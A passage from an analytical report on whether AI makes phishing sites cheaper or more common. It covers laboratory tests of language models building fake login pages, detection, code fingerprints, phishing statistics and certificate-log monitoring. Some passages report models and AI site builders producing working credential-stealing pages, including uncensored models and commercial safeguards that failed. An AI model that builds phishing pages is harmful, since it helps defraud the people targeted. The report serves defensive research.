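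The uncensored models did badly. With ordinary requests, no more than 35.9% of the pages that any of them made for a brand worked. This doesn't show that removing refusals makes little difference, because the four models have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set a model's size, and are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Ji and colleagues note that they had no uncensored model of comparable strength to test, and they limit their conclusion to small models.

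### The cost of a working page

A low success rate is less of an obstacle to a phisher than it seems, because anyone can test a page by typing in a made-up password. A phisher would need an average of 2.6 attempts to get a working page at a success rate of 38.7%, and 1.1 attempts at GPT-4.1's rate.

Generating the pages was fast and mostly cheap. Gemini took 22 seconds and cost $0.002 per page, or about a third of a cent per working page after allowing for failures. GPT-5.1 took 93 seconds and cost $0.71 per page, or about $2.10 per working page. Open and uncensored models, which a phisher can run without paying a provider, took between 6 seconds and 6 minutes. Malloy and Tegawende's agents generally took longer, up to 15 minutes, and their listed costs reached $1.70.

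In the earlier example, cutting the cost of a site from $20 to $2 turned a loss into a profit. The page now costs a fraction of a cent, which is no longer a meaningful part of that total. Most of the remaining cost is the domain or hosting account, and a better model does little to lower its price.

### Do AI-made pages evade detectors more often?

Ji and colleagues ran Phishpedia on screenshots of the generated pages and the kits. It flagged 15.5% of the generated pages and 53.1% of the kits. Phishpedia can recognise a brand only by its logo, and most of the generated pages didn't have one. GPT-4.1 drew logos well, and Phishpedia flagged 66.8% of its pages, a higher share than for the kits. Among the models in the table, the two with the highest similarity ratings also had the highest shares of pages flagged. A phisher can leave out the logo to avoid this kind of detector, but raters often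 cited a missing or broken logo when they explained their scores.

Saha Roy and colleagues tested the 160 highest-scoring chatbot pages on live sites against 160 human-made pages, of which 140 recreated designs from reported phishing sites and 20 were built by hand. All 320 were harmless and collected no data. The researchers reported the sites to Google Safe Browsing and two other services, then checked every hour for up to seven days how many of about 80 security tools flagged each one. They found no significant difference in detection between the two groups.

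This is better evidence than the Phishpedia result because it covers many tools and real web addresses, but it has limits. The researchers reported every site themselves, so the experiment does not show whether defenders would have taken longer to find the AI-made ones without those reports. A difference too small to be statistically significant among 160 pairs could still matter to someone running thousands of sites. The chatbots also date from 2023.

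Research on AI-written phishing messages suggests that they are harder to detect, but it does not settle the question for web pages. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies of AI-generated phishing emails, text messages and phone scripts, and excluded web pages. It also tested ten detectors on existing collections of messages, and nine did worse on AI-written text than on human-written text. The detector that did best on human-written phishing scored 0.78 there and 0.53 on AI-written phishing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The two kinds of text came from different collections, however, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge could explain the drop.

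One part of their experiment varied only the model used to generate the messages. The same detector scored 0.19 on messages written by Claude and 0.64 on those written by Llama, so a detector that works well against one model's output may fail against another's.

### Fingerprints in generated code

If logos and known kit code no longer identify a phishing page, defenders could look for traces of the tool that wrote it. Ji and colleagues found several, including that generated pages were much smaller than phishing kits. Depending on the model, the pages averaged between 199 and 811 tokens (short chunks of text) and between 17 and 49 HTML elements, while the kits averaged 28,551 tokens and 150 elements.

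The styling was also distinctive. The models often gave their login forms rounded corners and shadows but usually didn't specify the typeface or line spacing, whereas all four real login pages specified both. Ji and colleagues explain that a large company applies the same design rules across its whole site, while a model writes each page separately. Phishing kits contained outdated styling instructions left over from the older pages they copied.

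Similarity detectors miss the traces that models leave in a page's code because they measure other things. A logo matcher, for example, doesn't flag a page if it finds no logo. Ji and colleagues compared the text and structure of each page's code with that of the real login page, and AI-generated pages and phishing kits both had similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1. That comparison ignored CSS, where the models' traces are most visible.

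Pages that the same model made for the same brand also tended to look alike. Across all models and brands, 73% of screenshots fell into the largest group of near-identical pages for their model and brand. The share was 97.8% for GPT-4.1's Amazon pages. Defenders who found one such page could use it to search for others, much as they now do with phishing kits. This weakens the concern that AI will make every phishing site unique, at least when phishers use the model's output unchanged.

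These styling signs can show that AI built a page, but not that the page is phishing. Honest businesses use the same models to build websites, and their pages probably have the same rounded boxes and missing typefaces. Ji and colleagues compared the generated pages with only four legitimate ones, all from very large companies, so their data cannot show how often the signs would flag a legitimate site. They recommend combining the styling signs with others, such as a well-known brand's name next to a login or payment form, but they did not build or test such a detector.

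Clues that real phishing sites were made with AI are also inconclusive. In *Excessive Emojis as an AI Indicator ✨*, the security company Netcraft describes looking for emojis where visitors never see them, such as in code comments. Comments that explain every line at length are another sign. Commercial phishing kits also use emojis, though mostly in the messages that deliver stolen data to the phisher, so an analyst has to check where they occur. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* describes phishing pages that still contained text from the AI tool, including its warnings about phishing. Netcraft acknowledges in the same article that identifying AI-made sites is "not an exact science".

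Nobody has measured how long such fingerprints last. Some may survive an update, since Ji and colleagues found that models from the same family, such as two generations of Qwen, styled their pages alike. Others, such as comments and emojis, will probably disappear quickly because they are easy to delete. Netcraft also expects that emojis may become rarer as the tools mature. In the experiment by Begou and colleagues, one automated step that scrambled the code cut its similarity to LinkedIn's original from 93% to 56.6% and slightly worsened the page's appearance. Fingerprints are therefore most likely to catch careless phishers, and defenders would have to keep updating them as new models appear.

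### Famous brands, older models and no human help

Ji and colleagues deliberately studied only how the page is created, leaving out hosting, domain registration and attempts to avoid takedown. They didn't let anyone edit the code, so each success or failure can be credited to the model, but a phisher wouldn't work this way. Someone with modest skills could paste in the real logo or repair a form that does nothing. Begou and colleagues showed that software could already handle hosting and registration in 2023, at least with a registrar that had given permission for the study.

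Using well-known brands probably made the task easier for the model. Ji and colleagues avoided less familiar companies because a poor imitation might only reflect a lack of training data about the company. But AI could help phishers most with small banks and regional services, for which phishing kits seldom exist. The 18.2% logo rate and the 2.02 rating might be worse for such targets. However, customers of a small credit union may remember its login page less exactly than Amazon customers remember Amazon's, so a poorer copy might still fool them.

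The models were also old by late 2026. The most recent was a version of GPT-5.1 from November 2025, and the Gemini model was a low-cost one. The main failure, server code that doesn't save what the page sends, is an ordinary programming error, and models' coding ability has improved greatly since. That makes 38.7% a reasonable lower bound on what current models can do when they comply. How often they comply is a separate question, as GPT-5.1's results show. Safeguards in commercial products remain uneven. Netcraft reports that its staff used AI site builders, with little difficulty, to make two working copies of well-known services, with logins that stored passwords. The staff never published the pages.

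Better models should make working pages more common, but may not make victims more likely to fall for them. The execution test stops once a password is saved to a file, so it does not cover relay kits, which also have to capture a live session. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers often measure whether AI-generated phishing looks plausible, but seldom whether people click, disclose information or pay. The laboratory evidence therefore supports a much lower cost per page in the return formula, but gives no reliable estimate of how p changes.

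## What criminals do with AI, and what phishing counts show

Language models can write a working phishing page for a fraction of a cent, so phishers have good reason to use them, and security companies have caught some doing so. If AI had also made phishing much more profitable, the number of fake sites should have grown. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) and Interisle have both counted those sites for years, but over roughly the same period, one total stayed flat while the other doubled.

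### AI features in phishing kits

Sellers of phishing kits now offer AI as a feature. The security company Netcraft reported in April 2025 that Darcula, a kit that phishers rent, had gained a generative AI tool for building fake forms and translating them. Malwarebytes described AI features in a kit called BlueKit in October 2026. These features show what sellers expect their customers to want, but not how many fake sites customers built with them or whether those sites fooled more people than the kits' ordinary templates.

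Sellers of the phishing kit EvilTokens advertise on Telegram, charge $600 to $1,500 depending on the tier, and offer messages personalised for each victim, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026). A phisher who ran 100 sites on the cheapest tier would pay $6 a site for the kit, over a thousand times what the cheapest working page cost in the laboratory tests. Buyers are therefore probably paying mainly for things other than the pages, such as a way past multi-factor authentication.

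The security company Huntress observed a 1,380% increase in all device-code phishing from the second half of 2025 to the first four months of 2026, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), which had early access to the research. SC Media instead describes the figure as a rise in EvilTokens attacks and attributes it largely to AI. In device-code phishing, the victim approves the attacker's login on the real provider's page, so the increase is weak evidence about fake login sites. Axios also reports that criminals are automating whole attacks as well as emails, although they generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI.

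### Abuse of AI site builders

The evidence on site builders is more direct, because investigators found the pages in use. Okta, which sells login software, reported in July 2025 that phishers had used the AI site builder v0 to copy the sign-in page of one of its customers. The email security company Proofpoint reported in August 2025 that since February it had flagged as threats tens of thousands of web addresses a month from Lovable, another AI site builder.

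That figure counts addresses in emails, and many addresses can lead to one page. In one of the campaigns Proofpoint described, the AI-built Lovable page only showed visitors a puzzle to prove they were human, then sent them to a fake Microsoft login. That login ran on Tycoon, an ordinary relay kit, which stole the session.

Data on where phishing sites are hosted point the same way, but less clearly. *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (Domain Name Wire, 2025) describes Interisle's finding that abuse of subdomains at vercel.app and webflow.io had increased, while Google had reduced abuse of its own blogspot.com. Anyone can publish hand-written code at vercel.app, so more phishing there does not mean that more of it came from AI. *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers Netcraft research describing phishers turning to AI agents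 and to free hosting meant for developers, though only one in eight of the addresses in that research used free hosting.

These reports establish that criminals use AI to make phishing pages and that some of the pages reach real targets, but none gives the share of all phishing sites that AI built. Judging by the title of Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026), Cisco's security research group, Talos, cautiously described attackers in early 2026 as experimenting with AI.

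### APWG's totals

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) counts 3.8 million attacks in 2025, against 3.76 million in 2024. That is a rise of a few percent at most, in a year when AI site builders became widely available. If AI had set off a flood of new sites, it should appear in these figures.

The count then rose from 853,244 in the last quarter of 2025 to 971,181 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1,069,681 in the second. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) mistakenly calls the latest figure the highest since the third quarter of 2025, when the count was only 892,494. The last higher count was 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025, so the latest figure is about 5% below that of a year earlier.

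The latest quarterly rise came entirely in June 2026, when APWG recorded 425,808 attacks. April and May averaged about 322,000 a month, almost the same as the first quarter and close to the 2025 average of 317,000. The number of separate phishing email campaigns also more than doubled in June, from 20,129 to 45,156, so the increase was probably real and not just a backlog of reported addresses. One month of data is not enough to tell a lasting change from a few large campaigns.

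Whether phishing appears to be rising or falling depends on the starting month. June 2026 had 70% more attacks than September 2025, which had 251,056 according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*. But it had 29% fewer than April 2023, which had 597,789.

### Why Interisle's total doubled

Interisle publishes its figures on a website it runs, the Cybercrime Information Center. The site's *Phishing Activity* lists 4,251,720 attacks for May 2025 to April 2026, up from 1,963,390 in the previous twelve months. By this count phishing more than doubled, while APWG's count barely changed.

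The quarterly figures show when this happened. Interisle's quarters start a month later than APWG's, so their figures in the same row of the table cover slightly different dates.

| APWG quarter | APWG attacks | Interisle quarter | Interisle attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.9 to 1 million | Feb–Apr 2025 | 661,783 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 1,130,393 | May–Jul 2025 | 1,354,536 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 892,494 | Aug–Oct 2025 | 1,298,579 |
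| Oct–Dec 2025 | 853,244 | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 1,206,064 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 971,181 | Feb–Apr 2026 | 1,028,332 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 1,069,681 | May–Jul 2026 | 1,450,117 |

(The first APWG figure is what remains of the rounded 2025 total after subtracting the other three quarters.)

Nearly all of Interisle's growth came in one quarter in mid-2025, when attacks rose by 105% from the previous quarter. The raw reports it collected also doubled, from 958,855 to 1,917,635, according to the Cybercrime Information Center. APWG's count rose by only 10% to 30% that spring. Interisle's total then fell for three quarters before recovering, and its latest quarter is 7% above the same quarter a year earlier. Over the most recent year, the two organisations nearly agree, with APWG recording a small fall and Interisle a small rise.

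The Cybercrime Information Center gives no reason for the jump. Phishing may have surged, since the number of distinct domain names almost doubled too. But reports and domains could also have risen together because a data source widened its coverage. Interisle takes its reports from APWG, Spamhaus, and the phishing lists OpenPhish and PhishTank. In its 2025 study, it notes that adding data sources always raises the number of phishing sites found, and it treats its totals as a lower bound. AI is an unlikely explanation for the jump, because phishers would have had to adopt it within about three months and then use it less for the next nine.

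An October 2026 notice in Interisle's *Press Room* reports a 56% increase in phishing attacks, about half the rate in the yearly table. The two studies probably cover different twelve-month periods. A later period would show slower growth because its baseline would include part of the 2025 jump.

### What counts as one attack

The two organisations also define an attack differently. APWG counts the "unique bases" of the web addresses in reported phishing emails, because phishers may advertise one site through thousands of customised links. Interisle merges reports that share a hostname and a target and arrive within seven days of each other, according to Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology*.

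Suppose a phisher puts fake pages for Northmoor Bank and two other invented banks on separate hostnames under one domain, and emails 5,000 personalised links for each. Counting URLs gives 15,000, counting domains gives one, and Interisle's rule gives three attacks. If a second batch of reports about the same pages arrives ten days after the first, Interisle's rule gives six.

Interisle makes an exception for batches of random-looking domains, counting them as one attack if they share a target, a report date and a data source. A campaign using 500 such domains therefore adds one to the total if all the reports come in on the same day, and about ten if they are spread over ten days. Automation makes it easier to use more domains, and this rule would partly hide any resulting increase.

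These choices have a large effect. In early 2025 Interisle counted fewer attacks than APWG, even though APWG's data were one of its four sources. According to the Cybercrime Information Center, Interisle uses only the verified addresses in APWG's data. It also groups them more aggressively.

Two organizations' counts can also differ even when their sources overlap. *Insights into Blocklist Feeds and Phishing Detection* (Maroofi and Yousefi, 2025) compares Interisle's growth rates for maliciously registered domains with those of the NetBeacon Institute, which also tracks domain abuse. Over three years, Interisle's rates compound to a doubling and NetBeacon's to an increase of about 50%. In the first year, Interisle reported a 23% increase and NetBeacon a 15% decrease. Part of the gap arises because NetBeacon compares one July with the next, while Interisle compares whole years.

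All of these totals depend on reports from people and companies. APWG explains that mail systems sometimes recognise a phishing email as harmful and stop users from forwarding it to APWG. Better mail filters can therefore lower the count even if no phishers stop. The effect may be large, since the number of email campaigns reported to APWG fell by 56% between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while the number of phishing sites rose by 9%.

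### Did AI cause a surge?

Phishing counts have not simply risen as AI has improved. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and APWG counted nearly 600,000 attacks in April 2023, when chatbots still struggled to write a complete phishing page. Models improved greatly over the next three years, but the highest monthly count after April 2023, in June 2026, was about 172,000 lower.

Other events have moved phishing volumes sharply, which makes any effect of AI harder to see in the counts. Interisle links a drop in February 2023 to the shutdown of Freenom, a registry where phishers had obtained many domains. The volume of phishing tied to a single kit can also vary widely from month to month. Microsoft found that phishing that led to the Tycoon 2FA kit fell by 54% in January 2026, rose by 44% in February and fell by 15% in March. It attributes part of the declines to operations against the kit and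 against a service its users relied on.

Security companies often report faster growth. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) covers Proofpoint's finding that phishing detections grew 4.5-fold in Europe in a year and 1.5-fold worldwide. If Europe made up more than a seventh of the earlier detections, these figures imply that detections in the rest of the world fell. AI translation could explain some of the difference, since it helps phishers most in languages they don't speak. New European customers or a more sensitive filter could also explain some of it, because a company can only detect phishing that its products inspect.

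A flat count does not rule out a moderate effect from AI. If AI had led phishers to create 20% more sites while stricter mail filters cut the share that got reported by a sixth, APWG's total would not have changed. But the totals are evidence against the many-fold increase in fake sites that one might expect from the fall in page costs. Nearly free pages may have little effect on the number of sites because phishers still have to pay for other things, such as domains and message delivery.

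The channels criminals use to reach people show faster growth. Crane Authentication, a company that supplies data to APWG, found that phishing by text message grew by 40% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, and phishing by phone by 20%. ZeroFox, another contributor, recorded a 571% increase in threats through advertising on Meta's platforms, though that figure includes all kinds of scams and impersonation. Attempts to trick companies by email into making wire transfers, a scam that needs no fake site, rose by 88%. The security company Fortra attributes much of that rise to one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which it believes sends as many as six million emails a month. These increases are consistent with heavier use of AI to write messages, but none of the companies measured that.

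### How vendors arrive at an AI share

Some vendors estimate how much phishing is "AI-driven", and their figures differ widely. Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven* gives a figure of 86% for a six-month period from KnowBe4, which sells staff training and email security. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026), from another training company, puts the share of reported threats at 1% to 4% until late 2025, 56% in December 2025 and 40% in January 2026.

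The company doesn't explain in either set of key findings how it decides that AI was involved. AI involvement could mean that a model wrote the email from scratch, that a model translated an email a human wrote, or that a kit with an AI feature sent it. Each definition would give a different share. Classification errors could also affect the share. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of human-written emails would produce an AI share of 10% even if no phisher used AI.

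Hoxhunt's method put the share at only 1% to 4% for months, so it cannot have been flagging many human-written emails by mistake during that time. If the company didn't change the method in December, the jump may be genuine. But the share rose fourteenfold in one month and fell by 16 points in the next, which looks more like a few big campaigns than phishers changing their habits one by one.

Hoxhunt counts only emails that got past a company's filters and that an employee recognised and reported. If AI-written emails pass filters more easily, they will be over-represented. For example, if they made up 10% of all phishing emails and got through five times as often as the rest, they would make up 36% of the phishing emails that reach an inbox. But employees may overlook the best-written emails, which would then be missing from the count.

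Both estimates are about messages, and a message written with AI can lead to a page built with a ten-year-old phishing kit. According to Hoxhunt, 43% of AI-generated phishing emails use malicious links. If that proportion held in December 2025, about 24% of the emails reported that month were AI-generated and contained a malicious link. These figures don't show whether AI was used to make the linked pages.

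The high shares are also compatible with the flat totals. Suppose phishers send 100 emails and AI writes 4 of them, and a year later they still send 100 but AI writes 56. Phishers would have changed tools without causing a surge in phishing, though the new emails could still harm victims more if they are more persuasive.

### Lifetimes, targets and successful attacks

APWG and Interisle count how many phishing sites appear, but the danger depends on how long each one stays up and whom it reaches. If a million sites appear in a quarter and each lasts two days, about 22,000 are live at any moment. If each lasts one day, about 11,000 are live, though the quarterly total is the same. Phishers might also accept shorter lifetimes because sites have become easy to replace, in which case a stable count could hide a change in how they work.

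Better targeting could go unnoticed in the same way. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make smaller groups of victims worth attacking, and APWG's data contain a possible sign of this. APWG identified 427 imitated brands in the third quarter of 2025, 866 in the fourth and 941 in the second quarter of 2026. Half of those 941 appeared in five attacks or fewer. Matthew Harris, a senior product manager at Crane Authentication, told APWG that phishers were targeting many organisations that nobody had phished before, especially in telecoms.

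Interisle's data do not show the same increase in targeted brands. Interisle identified 1,623 brands in the autumn of 2025 and 1,598 in the Cybercrime Information Center's latest quarter, while attacks rose by 12%. APWG's figure could have doubled suddenly because its members began naming brands more carefully. A longer list of small targets would still be the sign most specific to AI in these counts, because phishing kits rarely cover small targets.

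Records of actual break-ins come closer to measuring whether attacks succeed. Talos helps organisations after break-ins and tries to establish how the attackers got in. Phishing accounted for over a third of the cases it could trace in the first quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security. Gibson (2026) reports in *ID-based attacks rife as phishing, authentication abuse on the rise* that phishing accounted for more than half of Talos's cases in the second quarter. In *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks*, Palmer (2026) also describes attackers improving their methods of evasion.

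Part of this rise comes from a fall in another kind of attack. Attacks on public-facing software, driven by a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, peaked at 62% of Talos's cases in 2025 and fell to 18% in early 2026. If phishing caused 19 of every 100 cases at the peak and only the software attacks had then declined, phishing's share would have climbed to 41% without any additional phishing cases. The later increase is harder to explain this way, because even if software attacks had then disappeared entirely, phishing's share would have risen only from 35% to about 43%. Phishing therefore probably gained on other methods in the spring of 2026, unless Talos calculated the two quarters' shares differently.

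These cases involve organisations that called in Talos, so they are a poor guide to fraud against bank customers. They also include phishing without a fake site, such as by attachment or phone call. A count of break-ins does not show whether AI wrote the email or the page, or whether the same employee would have fallen for a cruder one.

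## Certificate logs as an early warning

Counts of phishing sites depend on someone noticing a fake page and reporting it. Certificate Transparency (CT) logs can reveal a site's name before anyone notices the page, because they record the certificate that a new site needs. In the Northmoor example, the name entered the logs at 10:30 on Monday and the first customer typed a password at 13:00 on Tuesday. A monitor that recognised the name at once would have had more than 26 hours to act.

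### From log entry to alert

A monitor starts by reading new log entries, usually precertificates. It often gets them through Certstream, an open-source tool that turns the logs into a live stream. It then extracts every name that each certificate covers, sometimes dozens.

Next, the monitor discards domain names it doesn't need to examine. *Content-Agnostic Detection of Phishing Domains using Certificate Transparency and Passive DNS* (AlSabah, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that handled about 4.4 million names a day in batches of roughly 32,000. It dropped names that had stayed among the million most popular websites for a year and names on shared hosting platforms, which left about 25,000 per batch.

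The monitor then compares each name with a list of brands. For Northmoor Bank, it would look for "northmoor", misspellings such as "northmor", substituted characters such as "n0rthmoor", and the right name with the wrong ending. Many monitors score each name. Phishing Catcher, a free tool, adds points if the certificate comes from Let's Encrypt, which doesn't charge for certificates. Such a tool might give northmoor-secure-login.top points for the brand, for "secure" and "login", and for the hyphens. Kemp explains in *How to detect phishing websites in real-time using open source* that anyone can build this kind of system without paying for a service.

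If the score is high enough, a crawler visits the address. On Monday it would find nothing at the Northmoor address because the phisher doesn't upload the page until Tuesday, so the crawler has to keep returning. Once the page is up, it might be cloaked, so the operator may have to decide based on the domain name alone.

A domain's name alone is weak evidence of phishing. AlSabah and colleagues ran Squatphish, a tool that checks names against hundreds of brands, on their collection of domains. It flagged 17.7% of the phishing domains and 8% of the legitimate ones, including a search-marketing business whose name contained "google". At 4.4 million names a day, an 8% false-positive rate would produce about 350,000 false alarms. A bank that watches only for its own name gets far fewer, so an employee can check each one, but a blocklist that covers every brand would produce too many to check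 by hand.

### How early the names appear

Phishers can't easily avoid the logs, because Firefox requires log timestamps, as Chrome and Safari do, according to Mozilla. A phisher could avoid needing a certificate by using unencrypted HTTP, but Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* noted that Chrome was due to use HTTPS by default from October 2026.

In *DarkDNS*, Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) measured how soon new domains appear in certificate logs. From November 2023 to January 2024, they collected names from the certificate stream that were not yet in the daily zone files, then looked up when each domain was registered. They found 6.8 million new domains, half of them within 45 minutes of registration and about 30% within 15 minutes. Registries cause part of the delay, because a certificate authority cannot check a domain until it is in the live zone. The .com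 registry updates its zone about every minute, while most others take 15 to 30 minutes.

The 45-minute figure covers only the 42% of new registrations that the method caught before they appeared in the zone files. The other 58% had not obtained a certificate by then. About a fifth of all new domains therefore appeared in the stream within 45 minutes. The missed domains matter less for phishing, because a domain without a certificate is rarely ready for victims. AlSabah and colleagues found that half of the phishing domains that first appeared in the logs in 2020 had been registered between 1 and 300 days earlier. For such domains, the first certificate is a better sign of an approaching attack than the registration date.

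### Domains that vanish within a day

Sommese and colleagues also looked for domains that appear and disappear between two zone file snapshots. They found 68,042 candidates, about 1% of the new domains they detected, and confirmed 42,358. More than half of the confirmed domains disappeared within six hours. Two large registrars told them privately that such domains are mostly malicious and are usually removed because of abuse, suspended accounts or payment fraud.

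The team checked ten blocklists every day until the end of April 2024. The blocklists included only 5% of the confirmed short-lived domains, and 94% of those listings came after the domain had gone. The blocklists may have been slow, or some domains may never have been used in an attack because the registrar cancelled them within hours, for example when the buyer used a stolen card.

The 1% is a minimum. The registry for .nl, the Dutch domain ending, knew of 334 domains that had appeared and disappeared between snapshots, and the certificate method found only 99 of them (29.6%). Commercial data finds only some of the missing domains. On one day in May 2024, the team compared its results with a DomainTools feed that draws on passive DNS. Together, the two sources found 855 short-lived domains, but only 33% appeared in both.

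A name in the logs may also belong to a domain that no longer exists. At the time, a certificate authority could reuse its check of who controlled a domain for up to 398 days after making it, so it could issue a certificate after the domain had lapsed. This explains many of the candidates the team could not confirm.

*Lost in Transit*, a 2025 talk by Sommese, described a blocklist built from this work. The list adds about 700 deleted short-lived domains a day and blocks each for 24 hours, because DNS servers may keep directing people to a domain after its deletion. Quad9, a public DNS service that blocks harmful domains, adopted the list. In April and May 2025, Quad9 blocked about 42,000 of these domains, 78% of which were looked up at least once after deletion. Most received fewer than ten lookups, but mbhbank.one, an apparent imitation of MBH Bank, received 32,110 in a day. Lookups can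 come from mail servers and crawlers as well as customers, so they don't measure the number of victims.

### Classifiers that add passive DNS

A classifier can combine many weak clues that would be useless separately. AlSabah and colleagues trained one on about 12,000 phishing domains and 12,000 honest ones. They took the honest domains from the certificate logs instead of a list of famous websites, which made the test harder and more realistic. Their clues came from three sources:

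- **Certificates:** how many the domain has had, how close together they were, how long they last, and how many other names they cover.
- **Passive DNS:** how long people have been looking the domain up, how often, and how many network addresses have hosted it.
- **The name:** its length, its hyphens and how random it looks.

The classifier caught 90% of the phishing domains (recall), and 98% of the domains it flagged were phishing (precision). It wrongly flagged 0.3% of the legitimate domains, compared with 24% when it used only the domain name, 9.8% with only certificates and 5.9% with only passive DNS. The published figures do not quite agree, because 90% recall and a 0.3% false positive rate would give 99.7% precision on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate domains.

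These results probably overstate how well the classifier would work as an early warning. AlSabah and colleagues gathered the phishing domains after users had reported them. In an earlier sample gathered the same way, more than half of the domains no longer existed by that point. A short passive DNS history may therefore partly reflect the takedown. A domain that obtained its first certificate ten minutes ago has almost no history for the classifier to use.

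The team also tried the classifier on a live batch of names from 28 January 2021. It flagged 492 names, 21 of which the researchers judged to be mistakes. They checked the other 471 daily against Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of more than 70 scanners. After a week, those services had flagged 320. The classifier was up to seven days ahead on some names, although the team suspected that its own first scan had alerted some of the scanners.

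The remaining 151 names are harder to judge. Many were parked, for sale or under construction, and the researchers counted them as phishing because they imitated brands or used evasive techniques. If all 151 were harmless, the precision would be 65%. The number of alerts is also suspiciously high. At 492 per batch, the system would flag about 71,000 names a day, so in ten days it would flag about as many as the 690,502 phishing domains that Lim and colleagues collected for 2021 to 2024. Either that batch was unusual or many names appear in the logs repeatedly. One phishing domain, for example, obtained 225 certificates in under two years.

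In *MANTIS*, Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues (2025) instead looked for new domains on hosting infrastructure with a poor reputation. They report a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 86.9%, and say their system detected domains days to weeks before popular blocklists did. It covers malicious domains of every kind, so these figures do not show how well it finds phishing.

### Phishing sites and obscure honest sites

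Simple certificate clues distinguish phishing sites from famous websites much better than from ordinary ones. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared 762 phishing domains from abuse reports with 1,260 popular domains and 2,000 little-visited ones, all under the Danish .dk ending.

| Feature | Phishing | Little-visited | Popular |
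|---|---|---|---|
| Domains for which the team found a certificate | 35.4% | 42.6% | 88.1% |
| Median certificate lifetime | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Mean certificate lifetime | 109 days | 108 days | 179 days |
| Average number of names covered | 0.80 | 0.99 | 3.01 |
| Owner registered in Denmark | about 82% | about 90% | about 92% |

On most of these measures, phishing domains look like little-visited legitimate ones. Free certificates don't help tell them apart either. Let's Encrypt and Google's certificate authority issued 87.4% of the phishing certificates, but Let's Encrypt alone issued 87.6% of those for little-visited sites. About 20% of phishing names contained a hyphen, compared with roughly 5% of popular names, but the phishing and little-visited groups again overlapped.

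The 35.4% figure probably understates the share of phishing sites that have certificates. Pelekoudas and colleagues could not get access to their preferred sources of log data, so they used Netlas, a search engine with its own stored collection of certificates, which may miss recent or rarely seen ones. Netlas also returned no certificate for 11.9% of the popular domains, and the researchers think Netlas is the likely cause of the missing certificates.

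The phishing certificates may resemble legitimate ones because many of the domains were real sites that criminals broke into, with certificates obtained by their original owners. The team sorted the phishing domains by the kind of organisation their names suggested, placing 140 under local businesses, such as builders and hair salons, and 63 under personal websites. It took these as the sectors that phishers imitate, but few phishers would gain much by imitating somebody's blog. The team also examined each feature separately, so its results do not rule out a classifier that combines them.

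Comparing sites with each other gives a stronger signal. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of active websites, 32.67% of phishing sites and 2.07% of legitimate ones had the same screenshot and browser-tab icon as a site on a different registered domain, excluding free hosting. Sites on different domains shared a certificate in 11.78% of phishing cases and 1.38% of legitimate ones. The certificate match needs only log data, but the screenshot match has to wait until the page is live.

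### What the logs miss on free hosting

New sites on free hosting platforms often leave no log entry because the provider holds a wildcard certificate, which is valid for every name one level below a domain. Phishers can also use wildcard certificates on their own domains. For example, one for secure-login.top would show that domain in the logs but not a "northmoor" subdomain.

*Phishing in the Noise* (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, July 2026) examined sites on free hosting platforms that do leave a trace in certificate logs. The study compared phishing and legitimate sites on free platforms with phishing and popular legitimate sites elsewhere. It measured how strongly each feature of the address, certificate and log record was associated with free hosting and with phishing, on a scale (η) from 0 to 1.

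Free hosting had stronger associations than phishing did. Its strongest was with the number of subdomain levels (η = 0.54), while phishing's was with the certificate's period of validity (η = 0.31). Squaring η shows that hosting accounts for about 29% of the variation in subdomain levels, and phishing for about 10% of the variation in validity periods. The subdomain result is unsurprising, because a site on a free platform normally sits below the provider's domain. A classifier that treated extra subdomain levels as a sign of phishing would also flag hobbyists' sites.

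Nowak and colleagues also ran two existing CT-based detectors on free-hosting sites alone, and found that such detectors are hard to apply directly because the hosting providers control the certificates. AlSabah and colleagues' monitor avoided the problem by ignoring these sites, which were about 8% of its names. But KnowBe4's *[Heads Up] Crafty New Phishing Attacks Abuse Free Cloudflare Pages* (2025) describes fake bank and insurance login pages, hosted on a free Cloudflare service, that also collected authentication codes.

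### Shorter lifetimes and new log formats

Certificate lifetime is becoming a less useful clue, and it will hardly distinguish phishing sites from others once nearly every site has a short certificate. In data AlSabah and colleagues collected in 2020, about 30% of phishing domains had certificates lasting up to a year, while more than 90% of legitimate domains had 90-day certificates. By the first quarter of 2026, 86.6% of all certificates lasted between 47 and 100 days, according to TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026*. heise online's *Let's Encrypt* reported plans for six-day certificates, and in October 2026 Let's Encrypt posted a notice about 64-day certificates in its test environment. Feisty Duck's newsletter describes businesses preparing for a 47-day limit.

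Shorter certificate lifetimes also mean more log entries for the same number of sites. A site that renews only at expiry needs about four certificates a year at 90 days, eight at 47 days and 61 at six days. A monitor can skip names it has seen before, but only after reading each entry. TechnologyChecker, citing Cloudflare, reports that 10.94 billion certificates were logged in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,400 a second. That was 8.3% fewer than in the previous quarter, so the total does not rise steadily.

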